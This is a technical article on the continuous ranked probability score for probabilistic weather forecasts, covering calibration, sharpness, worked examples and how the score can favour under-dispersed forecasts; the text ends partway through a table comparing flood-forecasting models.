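# Proper Scoring Rules, Calibration and Sharpness: When the CRPS Favours Forecasts with Too Little Uncertainty

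## What a probability forecast is judged on

A probabilistic forecast assigns probabilities to the values an uncertain quantity might take, whereas an ordinary forecast names a single value. Weather services issue probabilistic forecasts for temperature, rain and wind, and central banks issue them for inflation. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is one of the most common ways to grade them. It compares the whole forecast with the value that occurred and gives one number, in the units of the quantity, where lower is better. The score combines how far the forecast narrows down the possible values with how far a user can trust its stated uncertainty, so a forecast with almost no stated uncertainty can sometimes outrank one whose uncertainty is right.

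### A forecast as a distribution

Suppose a weather service forecasts tomorrow's highest temperature in a city as a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on 20 °C with a standard deviation of 2 °C. The forecast's cumulative distribution function, F(z), is the probability that the highest temperature will be z or lower. Here F(18) is 0.16, F(20) is 0.50 and F(22) is 0.84. Plotted against temperature, F is a smooth curve that rises from 0 to 1.

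In practice, weather services usually represent the distribution with an ensemble, a finite set of sampled values called members. They make many slightly different versions of their best estimate of the current atmosphere and run a numerical model forward from each. Ten runs might give 17, 18, 18, 19, 20, 20, 21, 22, 22 and 23 °C. The cumulative distribution function of this ensemble is a step function that rises by a tenth for each member. Seven of the ten members are at or below 21 °C, so the ensemble gives a 30% chance of a temperature above that, compared with 31% from the bell curve.

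### Calibration and sharpness

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the outcomes occur. If the service gives a 30% chance of exceeding 21 °C on a hundred different days, the temperature should exceed 21 °C on about thirty of them. Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen (2017), in *Verification*, say that the outcome should be indistinguishable from a random draw from the forecast. Meteorologists often call calibration "reliability". *Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability?* (2025) points out that they use that word both for ensembles whose members are statistically indistinguishable from the truth and for event probabilities that match observed frequencies. Statisticians have also defined stricter forms of calibration, the strictest being auto-calibration.

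Sharpness is how concentrated the forecast distribution is. The bell curve above puts 90% of its probability between 16.7 and 23.3 °C, an interval 6.6 °C wide, and a sharper forecast would have a narrower one. Sharpness depends only on the forecast, so we can measure it before the day arrives, while measuring calibration requires a long record of forecasts and outcomes.

In *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) set out the principle that a forecaster should maximise sharpness subject to calibration, which much of the field has since adopted. Neither quality is enough alone. A service could ignore today's weather and issue the historical record for the date, say a bell curve centred on 18 °C with a standard deviation of 4 °C. Such climatological forecasts are "calibrated by construction" (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005, *Strictly Proper Scoring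 Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*), at least while the climate is stable, but a user learns nothing from them about tomorrow in particular. A point forecast of exactly 20 °C is as sharp as a forecast can be, but it gives zero probability to any temperature above 20 °C, which will occur on about half of such days, so it is badly miscalibrated unless the outcome is certain.

Gneiting and his co-authors conjectured that seeking the sharpest calibrated forecast amounts to seeking the true distribution, but they deliberately left open how strong the calibration must be. They showed that the most common definition of calibration is too weak by constructing forecasts that meet it but have a lower average variance than the true distributions of the outcomes.

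### Scores that make honesty the best policy

Ranking forecasters requires a score, and a badly chosen score encourages forecasters to game it. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) complained that grading schemes were leading weather forecasters to predict something other than what they thought would happen. His remedy for yes/no events is now called the Brier score. Its modern form is (r − o)², where r is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not.

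Suppose the true probability of exceeding 21 °C is p. A forecaster who states r then has an expected score of

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p(1 − p) + (r − p)².

The term p(1 − p) depends only on the weather. The penalty (r − p)² is zero only when r equals p, so reporting the true probability gives the best expected score. With p = 0.3, a forecaster who reports 0.3 has an expected score of 0.21, while one who rounds down to 0 has an expected score of 0.30. Small departures from p make little difference because the penalty grows with the square of the departure. Reporting 0.2 instead of 0.3 adds only 0.01 to the expected score.

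Brier's example was ten forecasts of rain, and rain fell on three of the ten occasions. He added the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so his scores are double the modern ones and range from 0 to 2. The actual forecasts scored 0.19. Forecasting a 30% chance of rain every time would have scored 0.42, and forecasting 0% every time would have scored 0.60. Brier wrote that a forecaster is "fooling nobody but himself" if he states only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them.

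A score with this property is proper: its expected value is best when the forecast equals the true distribution of the outcome. It is strictly proper if no other forecast does as well. In symbols, if S(F, y) is the penalty for forecast F when y occurs, and Y is an outcome from the true distribution G, propriety requires

E S(G, Y) ≤ E S(F, Y) for every F and G,

and strict propriety allows equality only when F = G. The same inequality covers a forecaster who does not know G and has only a best judgement. By that judgement, stating anything else will look like a loss.

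Plausible scores can fail the test. The predictive model choice criterion, which Gneiting and Raftery discuss, adds the squared error of the forecast's mean to the forecast's variance, so it penalises both error and vagueness. If tomorrow's temperature follows the bell curve with mean 20 °C and standard deviation 2 °C, the honest forecast has an expected penalty of 4 + 4 = 8, while a point forecast of 20 °C has an expected penalty of only 4 + 0 = 4. Whatever the true distribution, a forecaster minimises the expected penalty by reporting its mean with no uncertainty.

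Propriety guarantees only that no forecast has a better expected score than the true distribution. It does not determine how two wrong forecasts rank against each other. Forecasters almost never have the true distribution, so most comparisons in practice are between wrong forecasts.

### From one threshold to all of them

The step from yes/no events to whole distributions is due to Matheson and Winkler (1976), in *Scoring Rules for Continuous Probability Distributions*. An earlier report by the same pair, *The Elicitation of Continuous Probability Distributions* (1973), gives the reasoning. Existing scores for continuous quantities mostly looked at the forecast's density at the exact value that occurred, and gave no credit for probability placed nearby. Matheson and Winkler instead imagined an examiner who picks a threshold, turns the forecast into a yes/no statement ("the temperature will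 be at or below this value") and scores that. A forecaster who does not know the threshold in advance does best by being honest at every one. To keep the result from depending on an arbitrary pick, they added up the scores over all thresholds. With the Brier score at each threshold, the total is the CRPS:

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz,

where 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if the outcome y is at or below the threshold z and 0 otherwise.

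Suppose tomorrow's temperature turns out to be 22.5 °C. The forecast probability of 18 °C or less was 0.16, and the temperature was higher, so the Brier score at that threshold is 0.16², or about 0.03. For 22 °C or less the probability was 0.84, and the temperature was again higher, so the score is 0.71. For 23 °C or less the probability was 0.93, and the temperature was in that range, so the score is only 0.004. Integrating the Brier score over all thresholds gives 1.57 °C. A point forecast of 20 °C would have scored 2.5 °C, its absolute error.

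The CRPS compares the forecast's cumulative curve with a step that jumps from 0 to 1 at the outcome. It squares the height of the gap between them, then adds up the squares across all temperatures. *A Hydrologist's Guide to the CRPS* (Ruparell, Hunt and colleagues, 2025), a memorandum of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), describes the score as the area between the two, which omits the squaring that propriety depends on. If the true distribution is the bell curve above, the plain area averages 2.26 °C for the honest forecast and 1.60 °C for a point forecast of 20 °C, so it would reward a forecaster for leaving out the uncertainty. With the squaring, the honest forecast averages 1.13 °C and the point forecast stays at 1.60 °C.

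The expected CRPS splits just as the expected Brier score did. If the true distribution is G and the forecaster states F, it equals

∫ G(z)(1 − G(z)) dz + ∫ (F(z) − G(z))² dz.

The integral of G(1 − G) measures how spread out the outcomes are, which no forecaster can change on a given day. The integral of (F − G)² is the penalty for stating the wrong distribution. It is zero only when F and G are equal, which makes the CRPS strictly proper for distributions with a finite mean. The CRPS also equals the average distance between a draw from the forecast and the outcome, minus half the average distance between two independent draws from the forecast. This form is often easier to compute.

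### Checks on calibration

The CRPS is a single number, so forecasters need other tools to tell whether a poor value came from too much spread, too little spread, or a centre in the wrong place.

The probability integral transform (PIT) is the forecast's cumulative probability at the outcome, F(y). For an outcome of 22.5 °C it is 0.89. Over many days, a calibrated forecaster's PIT values spread evenly between 0 and 1, so their histogram is flat. For an ensemble, the equivalent is the rank of the outcome among the members. An outcome of 22.5 °C lies above nine of the ten members, so its rank is 10 out of a possible 11.

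A U-shaped histogram usually means the forecasts are under-dispersed, with too little spread for their errors, so outcomes fall in the tails too often. A hump in the middle means they are over-dispersed, with too much spread. A slope suggests bias. Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen produced all these shapes by simulating 100,000 outcomes with a standard deviation of 1. Forecasts with a standard deviation of 0.75 gave the U, and those with a standard deviation of 2 gave the hump.

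Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside a prediction interval. A 90% interval should contain the outcome nine times in ten. In the simulation just described, the 90% intervals would contain about 78% of outcomes for the narrow forecasts and 99.9% for the wide ones.

The spread-error ratio is the standard deviation of the forecast divided by the standard deviation of the error of its mean. It is 1 for a calibrated forecast. If the service states a standard deviation of 2 °C but the error of its mean has a standard deviation of 4 °C, the ratio is 0.5 and the forecast is under-dispersed. The ratio describes an average over many cases. Whitaker and Loughe (1998), in *The relationship between ensemble spread and ensemble mean skill*, argue that even a perfect ensemble need not show a high correlation between spread and skill from day to day.

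A forecaster can pass these checks and still be wrong. Gneiting and his co-authors simulated 10,000 occasions. For each one, they drew a state μ from a standard normal distribution and then an outcome from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1. The ideal forecaster sees μ and forecasts the true distribution. The climatological forecaster never sees μ and always forecasts a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2, the long-run distribution of the outcomes. The "unfocused" forecaster sees μ but blends the true distribution with a copy of it moved one unit up or down at random. "Hamill's forecaster", named after the meteorologist who devised the example, gives each case at random to one of three students. One student forecasts too high, one too low and one with too much spread. All four forecasters produced essentially flat PIT histograms.

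| Forecaster | Coverage of 90% interval | Average width of 90% interval | Average CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 90.0% | 3.29 | 0.56 |
| Hamill's | 89.5% | 3.62 | 0.61 |
| Unfocused | 90.1% | 3.68 | 0.63 |
| Climatological | 90.7% | 4.65 | 0.78 |

Coverage hardly separates them. The widths and the CRPS do, and both put the ideal forecaster first.

### What "trade-off" means

A forecaster can gain sharpness without losing calibration, though people often speak of a trade-off between the two. In the table, the ideal forecaster's intervals are about 30% narrower than the climatological forecaster's and cover just as well, because the ideal forecaster knows more.

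Better information can improve both calibration and sharpness. Gneiting and his co-authors also compared methods of forecasting wind speed two hours ahead at a wind farm on the border of Oregon and Washington, over 5,136 occasions in 2003. A standard time-series method using the site's own readings had a hump-shaped PIT histogram, and its 50% intervals contained 55.6% of outcomes. A method that also used readings from two nearby weather towers, and distinguished between wind regimes, had a flat histogram, and its 50% intervals contained 51.2% of outcomes. Its 90% intervals were about a fifth narrower than the standard method's, though they contained slightly too few outcomes (88.4%). Its CRPS was 0.97 metres per second, compared with 1.12 for the standard method.

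The trade-off that matters for the CRPS is that a forecast can make up in its score for doing badly on one quality by doing well on the other. Suppose the simulation had a fifth forecaster who sees μ, like the ideal forecaster, but issues it as a point forecast. This is a collapsed forecast, one that is probabilistic in name but has a spread close to zero, and its 90% interval contains almost no outcomes. Its long-run average CRPS is √(2/π), or about 0.80, exactly the same as that of the perfectly calibrated climatological forecaster (the 0.78 in the table differs because of sampling noise). If μ varied a little more from case to case, the collapsed forecast would score better than the climatological one. It would still score worse than the ideal forecaster, who has the same information but also states the spread, and scores 0.56.

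## Computing the CRPS and reading its two terms

The collapsed forecaster and the climatological forecaster get the same CRPS for different reasons. The score's two-term form, the average distance from a draw to the outcome minus half the average distance between two draws, makes this visible:

CRPS(F, y) = E|X − y| − ½E|X − X'|.

Here X and X' are the two independent draws, E|X − y| is the error term and ½E|X − X'| is the spread term. In the simulation with the hidden state μ, the climatological forecaster has an average error term of 1.60 and a spread term of 0.80. The collapsed forecaster has an error term of 0.80 and a spread term of zero, so both score 0.80.

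Gneiting and Raftery made this form familiar to forecasters. It has several names, including the "kernel representation" (*A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool*, 2024) and the "energy form" (*Ensemble forecasts*, in the documentation for scoringrules, a software package for scoring forecasts).

### Why the two forms are equal

The distance between 18 °C and 21 °C is 3 °C, which is also the length of the range of thresholds between them. The average distance between a draw and the outcome is therefore the integral, over all thresholds z, of the probability that z lies between them. *Evaluating forecasts for high-impact events using transformed kernel scores* (2022) proves the identity this way for a more general score that can weight some thresholds more than others.

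A threshold below the outcome separates it from the draw when the draw is at or below z, which has probability F(z). A threshold at or above the outcome separates them when the draw is above z, which has probability 1 − F(z). Two independent draws fall on opposite sides of z with probability 2F(z)(1 − F(z)), since either of them can be the lower one, and the half in the spread term cancels the 2. Subtracting the spread term from the error term at each threshold leaves

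- below the outcome: F − F(1 − F) = F²
- at or above the outcome: (1 − F) − F(1 − F) = (1 − F)².

The CRPS integral adds up the Brier scores at all thresholds. For the bell curve centred on 20 °C and an outcome of 22.5 °C, the threshold of 22 °C contributes 0.84 to the error term and 0.13 to the spread term, and the difference, 0.71, is the Brier score at that threshold. The subtraction is defined only if the forecast has a finite mean, because otherwise both terms are infinite.

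The error term is the unsquared area between the forecast's curve and the step at the outcome. Used alone as a score, it would reward a forecaster for leaving out uncertainty. Subtracting the spread term removes that reward, as does squaring the difference between the curve and the step.

### A three-member ensemble by hand

Suppose an ensemble has the members 1, 3 and 5, and the outcome is 4. The members are 3, 1 and 1 away from the outcome, so the error term is 5/3, or 1.667. To get the spread term, we list all nine ordered pairs of members, including each member paired with itself. Three pairs have a distance of 0, four have a distance of 2 and two have a distance of 4. The average distance is 16/9, and the spread term is half of that, or 0.889. The CRPS is 1.667 − 0.889 = 0.778.

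The integral gives the same answer. The ensemble's cumulative curve is 1/3 between 1 and 3, and 2/3 between 3 and 5. The outcome's step function jumps from 0 to 1 at 4. The gap between them is 1/3 from 1 to 3, 2/3 from 3 to 4, and 1/3 from 4 to 5. Squaring each gap, multiplying by the length of its interval and adding the results gives 2/9 + 4/9 + 1/9 = 7/9, or 0.778.

This calculation treats the three members as the whole forecast. If they are a small sample from a wider distribution, pairing members with themselves understates that distribution's spread, so the spread term needs a correction for the number of members.

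The next table keeps the outcome at 4 and the ensemble mean at 3, and changes only the spread.

| Members | Error term | Spread term | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 3 | 1.000 | 0 | 1.000 |
| 2, 3, 4 | 1.000 | 0.444 | 0.556 |
| 1, 3, 5 | 1.667 | 0.889 | 0.778 |
| −1, 3, 7 | 3.000 | 1.778 | 1.222 |

Going from 3, 3, 3 to 2, 3, 4 leaves the error term unchanged, because one member moves towards the outcome by as much as another moves away. The spread term grows, so the score improves. Once the top member has passed the outcome, further widening moves both outer members away from it, and the score worsens because the error term grows faster than the spread term. The ensemble 2, 3, 4 has the best score in the table for this one outcome, but deciding which spread is right requires averaging scores over many outcomes.

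Comparing every pair becomes slow for large ensembles, since a thousand members make a million pairs. It is quicker to sort the members first. If x₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest of M members, the spread term is

(1/M²) Σ (2i − M − 1) x₍ᵢ₎.

For 1, 3 and 5 the weights are −2, 0 and 2, and the result is again 8/9. *Source code for weatherbenchX.metrics.probabilistic* (2025), from Google's WeatherBench-X code for evaluating weather models, uses the same shortcut and includes the correction for few members. It computes the two terms separately before combining them, so a user can report both.

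Some forecasters publish quantiles instead of ensemble members. The CRPS of a quantile forecast is twice the integral, over α from 0 to 1, of (1{q(α) ≥ y} − α)(q(α) − y), where the forecast gives the outcome a probability α of being at most q(α). The general formula in the scoringrules documentation leaves out the factor of 2, although the ensemble version on the same page includes it.

### The formula for a normal forecast

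A normal forecast with mean μ and standard deviation σ needs no sampling. With w = (y − μ)/σ, the outcome's distance from the forecast mean in standard deviations, the score is

CRPS = σ { w[2Φ(w) − 1] + 2φ(w) − 1/√π },

where Φ and φ are the cumulative distribution function and the density of the standard normal distribution. earthkit-meteo's *earthkit.meteo.score.crps_from_gaussian*, the documentation of a Python function for meteorologists, gives the formula in this form. Gneiting and Raftery print it with the opposite sign, because they treat higher scores as better.

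The last piece, σ/√π or about 0.56σ, is the spread term, which is half the average absolute difference between two independent draws from the forecast. That difference is normal with mean zero and standard deviation σ√2. The average absolute value of a normal variable with mean zero is √(2/π) times its standard deviation, so the average absolute difference is 2σ/√π, and half of that is σ/√π. The rest of the formula is the error term.

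For the forecast of 20 °C with a standard deviation of 2 °C and an outcome of 22.5 °C, w is 1.25. The error term is 2.70 °C, the spread term is 1.13 °C and the CRPS is 1.57 °C, matching the result from the integral.

### What the terms are not

Many papers give the two terms names that can mislead. *Extreme events evaluation using CRPS distributions* (Taillardat, Fougères and colleagues, 2019) calls them a calibration term and a sharpness term. It cites Gneiting and Raftery, who give the formula without those labels.

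The error term does not measure calibration. In the simulation it averages 0.80 for the collapsed forecaster, 1.13 for the ideal forecaster and 1.60 for the climatological forecaster, so it is lowest for the only one of the three that is badly calibrated. A forecaster who wanted to minimise the error term alone would state the median of the outcome with complete certainty.

The error term depends on how far the centre of the forecast is from the outcome and how widely the draws scatter around that centre. Adding independent noise with mean zero to every draw never reduces the average distance to the outcome and usually increases it. The error term therefore already penalises a vague forecast.

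"Sharpness" is a more defensible name for the spread term, which depends only on the forecast and is small when the forecast is sharp. But the CRPS subtracts this term, so a larger value improves the score. *TRIE* (Srikishan, Santos and colleagues, 2026), a framework for evaluating models of physical systems with random forcing, mistakenly says that the second term "rewards sharpness by penalizing unnecessary spread". In the hand example, the spread term lowers the CRPS by 0.889 for the ensemble 1, 3, 5 and by 0 for the ensemble 3, 3, 3. The formula in *TRIE* is correct, but the description could lead a reader whose forecast has collapsed to take a spread term near zero for a good sign.

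Other recent papers vary in how well they describe the two terms. *ForcingDAS* (2026) calls them "accuracy" and "sharpness". The first name is reasonable if the reader remembers that it means the accuracy of single draws, not of the ensemble mean. *Scaling Laws of Global Weather Models* (2026) says that the CRPS rewards forecasts that are sharp and well calibrated, but explains "well-calibrated" as having an ensemble mean close to the observation. By that definition, a collapsed ensemble with a good mean would count as calibrated. *Predict-Project-Renoise* (2026) correctly says that the second term "encourages spread".

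In *Learning calibrated probabilistic forecasts using Koopman mode decomposition and the continuous ranked probability score*, Kent and Turner (2026) say that the first term of the CRPS penalises an over-dispersed forecast, while the second gives little reward to an overconfident one.

A forecaster cannot gain by making the ensemble enormously wide, even though the score gives credit for spread. The ECMWF memorandum explains this by noting that the CRPS is proper, but the two terms show it more directly. The distance between two members can never exceed the sum of their distances to the outcome. Averaged over all pairs, the spread term therefore can never exceed the error term, so the score cannot fall below zero however wide the ensemble is. Widening the ensemble beyond the true uncertainty also makes the score worse on average. If the true standard deviation is 2 °C and a forecaster with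 the right mean states 4 °C, the average error term rises by 1.31 °C and the spread term by only 1.13 °C.

### Comparing the two terms

The spread term is also the score that a forecaster should expect to get. *Uncertainty Quantification for Regression using Proper Scoring Rules* (2025) derives this in two lines. If the forecast is right, the outcome is one more draw from it, so the average distance between a draw and the outcome is the same as the average distance between two draws. The expected score is then

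E|X − X'| − ½E|X − X'| = ½E|X − X'|.

This gives a check that takes little computation. If outcomes behave like draws from the forecasts, then over many cases the average spread term should be half the average error term and equal to the average CRPS. If the ratio of spread term to error term is close to zero, the forecast has collapsed. The forecaster should average each term over all cases before dividing, because single cases vary a great deal. On the day with an outcome of 22.5 °C, the ratio was 0.42 rather than 0.5, although nothing was wrong with the forecast.

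The ECMWF memorandum contains an error in its passage on the energy score, which extends the CRPS to several quantities at once. It states that when the forecast is perfect, the distance from a member to the observation is half the distance between two members. The two distances are equal, and the factor of one half appears only because the score halves the distance between members.

*weatherbench2.metrics.CRPS*, part of the documentation for the weather model benchmark WeatherBench 2, defines the same check without the half, as E|X − X'| divided by E|X − Y|. This ratio is 1 when the forecast has the same distribution as the outcome, 0 only when the forecast is a constant, and always below 2. In *Diffusion Distillation for Efficient Weather Ensembles*, Yang, Briant and colleagues (2026) used it on compressed versions of GenCast, a weather model that needs 39 neural network passes for each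 forecast step. They compared their own single-pass version with versions made by two older compression methods. The older methods produced competitive ensemble means at short lead times, but their ratios were below 1, and their CRPS worsened faster with lead time.

For unbiased normal forecasts, the ratio follows from the spread-error ratio. *Unbiased calculation, evaluation, and calibration of ensemble forecast anomalies* (2024) uses a formula for the expected CRPS that Leutbecher and Haiden published in 2021:

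CRPS = (ε/√π)(√(2 + 2s²) − s),

where ε is the standard deviation of the error of the ensemble mean and s is the spread-error ratio. The part with the square root is the error term and the part with the single s is the spread term, so the ratio of spread term to error term is s/√(2 + 2s²).

| Spread-error ratio s | Spread term ÷ error term | Same ratio without the half |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
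| 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.34 |
| 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.63 |
| 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 1.26 |
| 4 | 0.69 | 1.37 |

The ratio responds well to missing spread and poorly to excess spread. However wide an unbiased normal forecast becomes, its ratio stays below 0.71.

Yang and colleagues call the ratio in the last column the spread–skill ratio, but others use that name for the standard deviation of the ensemble divided by the root-mean-square error of its mean. For unbiased normal forecasts, both ratios are 0 if the forecast has no spread and 1 if it is calibrated, but they differ at every other value. Such a forecast with half the spread it needs has a ratio of 0.5 by the standard deviations and 0.63 by the CRPS terms, so the CRPS ratio makes the shortfall look milder. The WeatherBench-X documentation defines its spread–skill ratio as spread divided by error, but the code divides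 error by spread, so an under-dispersed forecast gets a value above 1.

### How a bad forecast can pass

A ratio of one half is necessary for calibration but not sufficient. WeatherBench 2 warns that its version of the ratio can equal 1 even when the forecast and the outcome have different distributions. Examples are easy to construct.

The ratio doesn't measure how much a forecaster knows. The ideal and climatological forecasters both have a ratio of exactly one half, since both are calibrated. The unfocused forecaster, who mixes the true distribution with a shifted copy of it, has the same ratio, with an error term of 1.26 and a spread term of 0.63.

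A forecast can pass even with far too much spread. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance of 0 °C and a 50% chance of 40 °C every day, and the temperature always falls somewhere in between. The distances from the outcome to the two values add up to 40 °C, so the error term is 20 °C. Two independent draws differ by 40 °C half of the time, so the spread term is 10 °C. The ratio of the spread term to the error term is therefore one half every day, yet the CRPS is a very poor 10 °C. If the outcomes have a mean of 20 °C and a standard deviation of 2 °C, the spread-error ratio is 10, which shows that the spread is far too large.

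Bias also lowers the ratio, because it increases the error term without changing the spread term. If the true standard deviation is 2 °C and a forecaster states it correctly but centres the forecast 2 °C too high, the ratio falls to 0.40. An unbiased forecaster who stated only about 70% of the true standard deviation would get the same value. A low ratio therefore shows that the errors are too large for the stated spread, but not whether the forecast is too narrow or biased.

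Bias and excess spread can also cancel in the ratio of the two terms. Suppose the forecaster states a standard deviation of 4 °C, twice the true one, and centres the forecast 3.3 °C too high. The average error term is 4.50 °C and the spread term is 2.26 °C, so the ratio is 0.50. The CRPS is 2.24 °C, about double the 1.13 °C of an honest forecast. Dividing the forecast's standard deviation by the root-mean-square error of its mean doesn't help much, because that error includes the bias and the result is 1.04. *Predict-Project-Renoise* also warns that a value of 1 for this spread-error ratio is necessary but not sufficient. The fault shows up if the forecaster removes the bias first, which makes the spread-error ratio 2, and in the PIT histogram, because about 95% of the outcomes fall below the centre of the forecast.

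## How much the CRPS charges for missing uncertainty

The CRPS penalises too little spread only lightly. For a normal forecast with the right mean, leaving out half of the spread raises the expected score by 8%, and leaving out all of it raises the score by 41%. A forecaster can offset penalties of that size by predicting the centre more accurately, so a forecast with almost no stated uncertainty can outrank a calibrated one.

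### The penalty formula

The formula for unbiased normal forecasts in the last section is a special case of one that Leutbecher and Haiden (2020), in *Understanding changes of the continuous ranked probability score*, derived to help developers of weather models work out why a score had changed. They call the underlying model "homogeneous Gaussian". Every quantity in it is normal, and the typical error and the spread stay the same from case to case. In a talk on the same work, Leutbecher and Haiden (2020), in *Understanding the link between ensemble mean error variance, spread-error ratio, mean error*, write the model out:

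- the outcome y is normal with mean 0 and variance ω²
- the ensemble mean is αy + βη + bias
- each member is the ensemble mean plus σζ.

Here α is the share of the outcome's departure from its long-term average that the ensemble mean captures, β is the standard deviation of the random error in the ensemble mean, and σ is the spread of the members. η and each member's ζ are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The error of the ensemble mean then has an average equal to the bias and variance ε² = (1 − α)²ω² + β².

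The expected score depends on only three quantities: ε, the spread-error ratio s = σ/ε, and the bias divided by ε, which we call b. For an ensemble with unlimited members it is

C = (ε/√π) [ √(2 + 2s²) exp(−b²/(2 + 2s²)) + √π b erf(b/√(2 + 2s²)) − s ],

where erf(z) is the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and variance ½ lies between −z and z. Without bias this becomes

C = (ε/√π) [ √(2 + 2s²) − s ].

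The part with the square root is the error term. The difference between a member and the outcome is normally distributed with variance ε² + σ², so its average absolute value is √(2/π) times √(ε² + σ²).

The bracket reaches its minimum of 1 when s = 1, so the best expected score for a given ε is ε/√π, or 0.56ε. The table shows how far other values of s raise the score. Its last column gives the percentage by which a forecaster with that ratio would have to reduce ε to match a calibrated competitor.

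| Spread-error ratio s | Coverage of 90% interval | CRPS above the optimum | Cut in ε that makes up for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 41.4% | 29.3% |
| 0.25 | 32% | 20.8% | 17.2% |
| 0.5 | 59% | 8.1% | 7.5% |
| 0.8 | 81% | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 90% | 0 | 0 |
| 1.25 | 96% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| 2 | 99.9% | 16.2% | 14.0% |
| 4 | over 99.9% | 83.1% | 45.4% |

### A flat bottom and a limited charge

The excess is roughly (s − 1)²/4 when s is near 1, so a forecast with 10% too little spread scores only 0.3% worse than the optimum. Small gaps between the stated and true cumulative curves add little to the score because the CRPS squares them. At s = 0.8, outcomes fall outside the 90% interval nearly twice as often as they should, which many users would notice, yet the score rises by only about 1%. This rise is smaller than the sampling error in the simulation of 10,000 occasions, where the climatological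 forecaster averaged 0.78 instead of 0.80. Comparing two forecasts on the same occasions cancels some of this noise, but a developer still needs a long record to detect a 1% difference.

The curve is much steeper near s = 0 than near s = 1. When a collapsed forecast gains a little spread, the outcome usually still lies well outside the ensemble. The members that move towards it offset those that move away, so the error term hardly changes, while the spread term grows in proportion to the spread. A quarter of the required spread removes half of the CRPS penalty for collapse, and half of the required spread removes four-fifths. Someone who tunes an ensemble by its CRPS therefore has a strong reason to increase the spread from zero but very little reason to raise s from 0.8 to 1.

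The penalty for missing spread also has an upper limit. The CRPS of a point forecast is its absolute error, so an outcome that the forecast gave zero probability adds only its distance from the forecast to the score. With normal errors of standard deviation ε, that distance averages 0.80ε, compared with an average CRPS of 0.56ε for a forecast with the correct spread.

The increase depends on the distribution, but stating the median with certainty can at most double the honest forecast's expected score. The honest forecast's expected score is half the average distance between two independent outcomes. The point forecast's expected score is the average distance between the median and the outcome. No value has a smaller average distance to the outcome than the median, so this score is at most the full average distance between two independent outcomes. A fair coin toss recorded as 0 or 1 reaches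 the limit, with an expected score of 0.25 for the honest forecast and 0.50 for the point forecast. The increase is 50% for an outcome spread evenly over an interval and 33% for a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than the normal.

The CRPS barely penalises missing uncertainty about rare events. Suppose a street has a 1% chance of a flood one metre deep and otherwise stays dry. A forecast that gives these probabilities has an expected CRPS of 0.0099 m. A forecast that rules out a flood has an expected CRPS of 0.0100 m, which is only 1% worse, even though it leaves out the risk that residents want to know about.

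The penalty for too much spread has no such limit. As s grows, the bracket approaches 0.41s, and a forecast with 2.8 times the spread it needs scores as badly as a collapsed one. For unbiased normal forecasts, multiplying the correct spread by a factor k > 1 raises the expected CRPS exactly k times as much as dividing it by k, so doubling the spread raises the score by 16.2% and halving it raises the score by 8.1%. Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani (2025), in *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting*, prove that in every family of distributions that differ only in scale, the CRPS gives a better expected score to a forecast that understates the spread by a given factor than to one that overstates it by the same factor.

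### A known signal plus unknown noise

The formula gives exact scores for the simulation with the hidden state μ. In that simulation, each outcome is the sum of the signal μ and unpredictable noise, both with a variance of 1.

- The ideal forecaster has ε = 1 and s = 1, so the expected score is 1/√π = 0.564.
- The climatological forecaster has ε = √2 and s = 1, so the expected score is √2/√π = 0.798.
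- The collapsed forecaster has ε = 1 and s = 0, so the expected score is again √2/√π = 0.798.

The two forecasters tie because the signal and the noise have the same variance. The climatological forecaster ignores the signal, which multiplies ε by √2, and the collapsed forecaster leaves out the spread, which multiplies the bracket by √2. Each loses 0.234 as a result, but only the climatological forecast would show a user that extreme values are possible.

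Changing the strength of the signal breaks the tie. The next table keeps the variance of the noise at 1.

| Variance of the signal | Ideal | Collapsed | Climatological |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.564 | 0.798 | 0.691 |
| 1 | 0.564 | 0.798 | 0.798 |
| 2 | 0.564 | 0.798 | 0.977 |
| 4 | 0.564 | 0.798 | 1.262 |

The collapsed forecaster beats the climatological one whenever the signal accounts for more than half of the outcome's variance. Developers often use climatology as the baseline for new forecasts. In a predictable setting, a forecast can easily beat it without conveying any usable information about uncertainty.

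### When a point forecast wins

The same reasoning applies to any two unbiased forecasts with normal errors. A point forecast whose error has standard deviation ε₁ has an expected score of √2 ε₁/√π. A calibrated forecast whose mean has error ε₂ has an expected score of ε₂/√π. The point forecast wins if

ε₁ < ε₂/√2 ≈ 0.707 ε₂,

that is, if the standard deviation of its error is more than 29% smaller, or equivalently if its error variance is less than half as large. A calibrated temperature forecast with a standard deviation of 2 °C has an expected score of 1.13 °C. A rival who issues point forecasts with an error of 1.4 °C has an expected score of 1.12 °C and comes first.

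The threshold depends on the shape of the errors. The point forecast needs an error only 25% smaller if both forecasts have Laplace errors, and 33% smaller if both have errors spread evenly over an interval. A forecast that includes part of the required spread needs a much smaller advantage. With normal errors and a spread-error ratio of 0.5, an error 7.5% smaller is enough.

A real example comes from *Flood forecasting using a physics-guided conditional denoising diffusion probabilistic model* (2026), which compares water depth forecasts from three versions of a diffusion model, a model that generates samples by gradually removing noise. Two versions, labelled 100 m and 150 m, are conditioned on extra input, and the third is unconditioned.

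| Version | Spread-error ratio | CRPS | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 m | 0.45 | 0.019 m | 0.014 |
| 100 m | 0.35 | 0.036 m | 0.019 |
| Unconditioned | 0.73 | 0.040 m | 0.045 |

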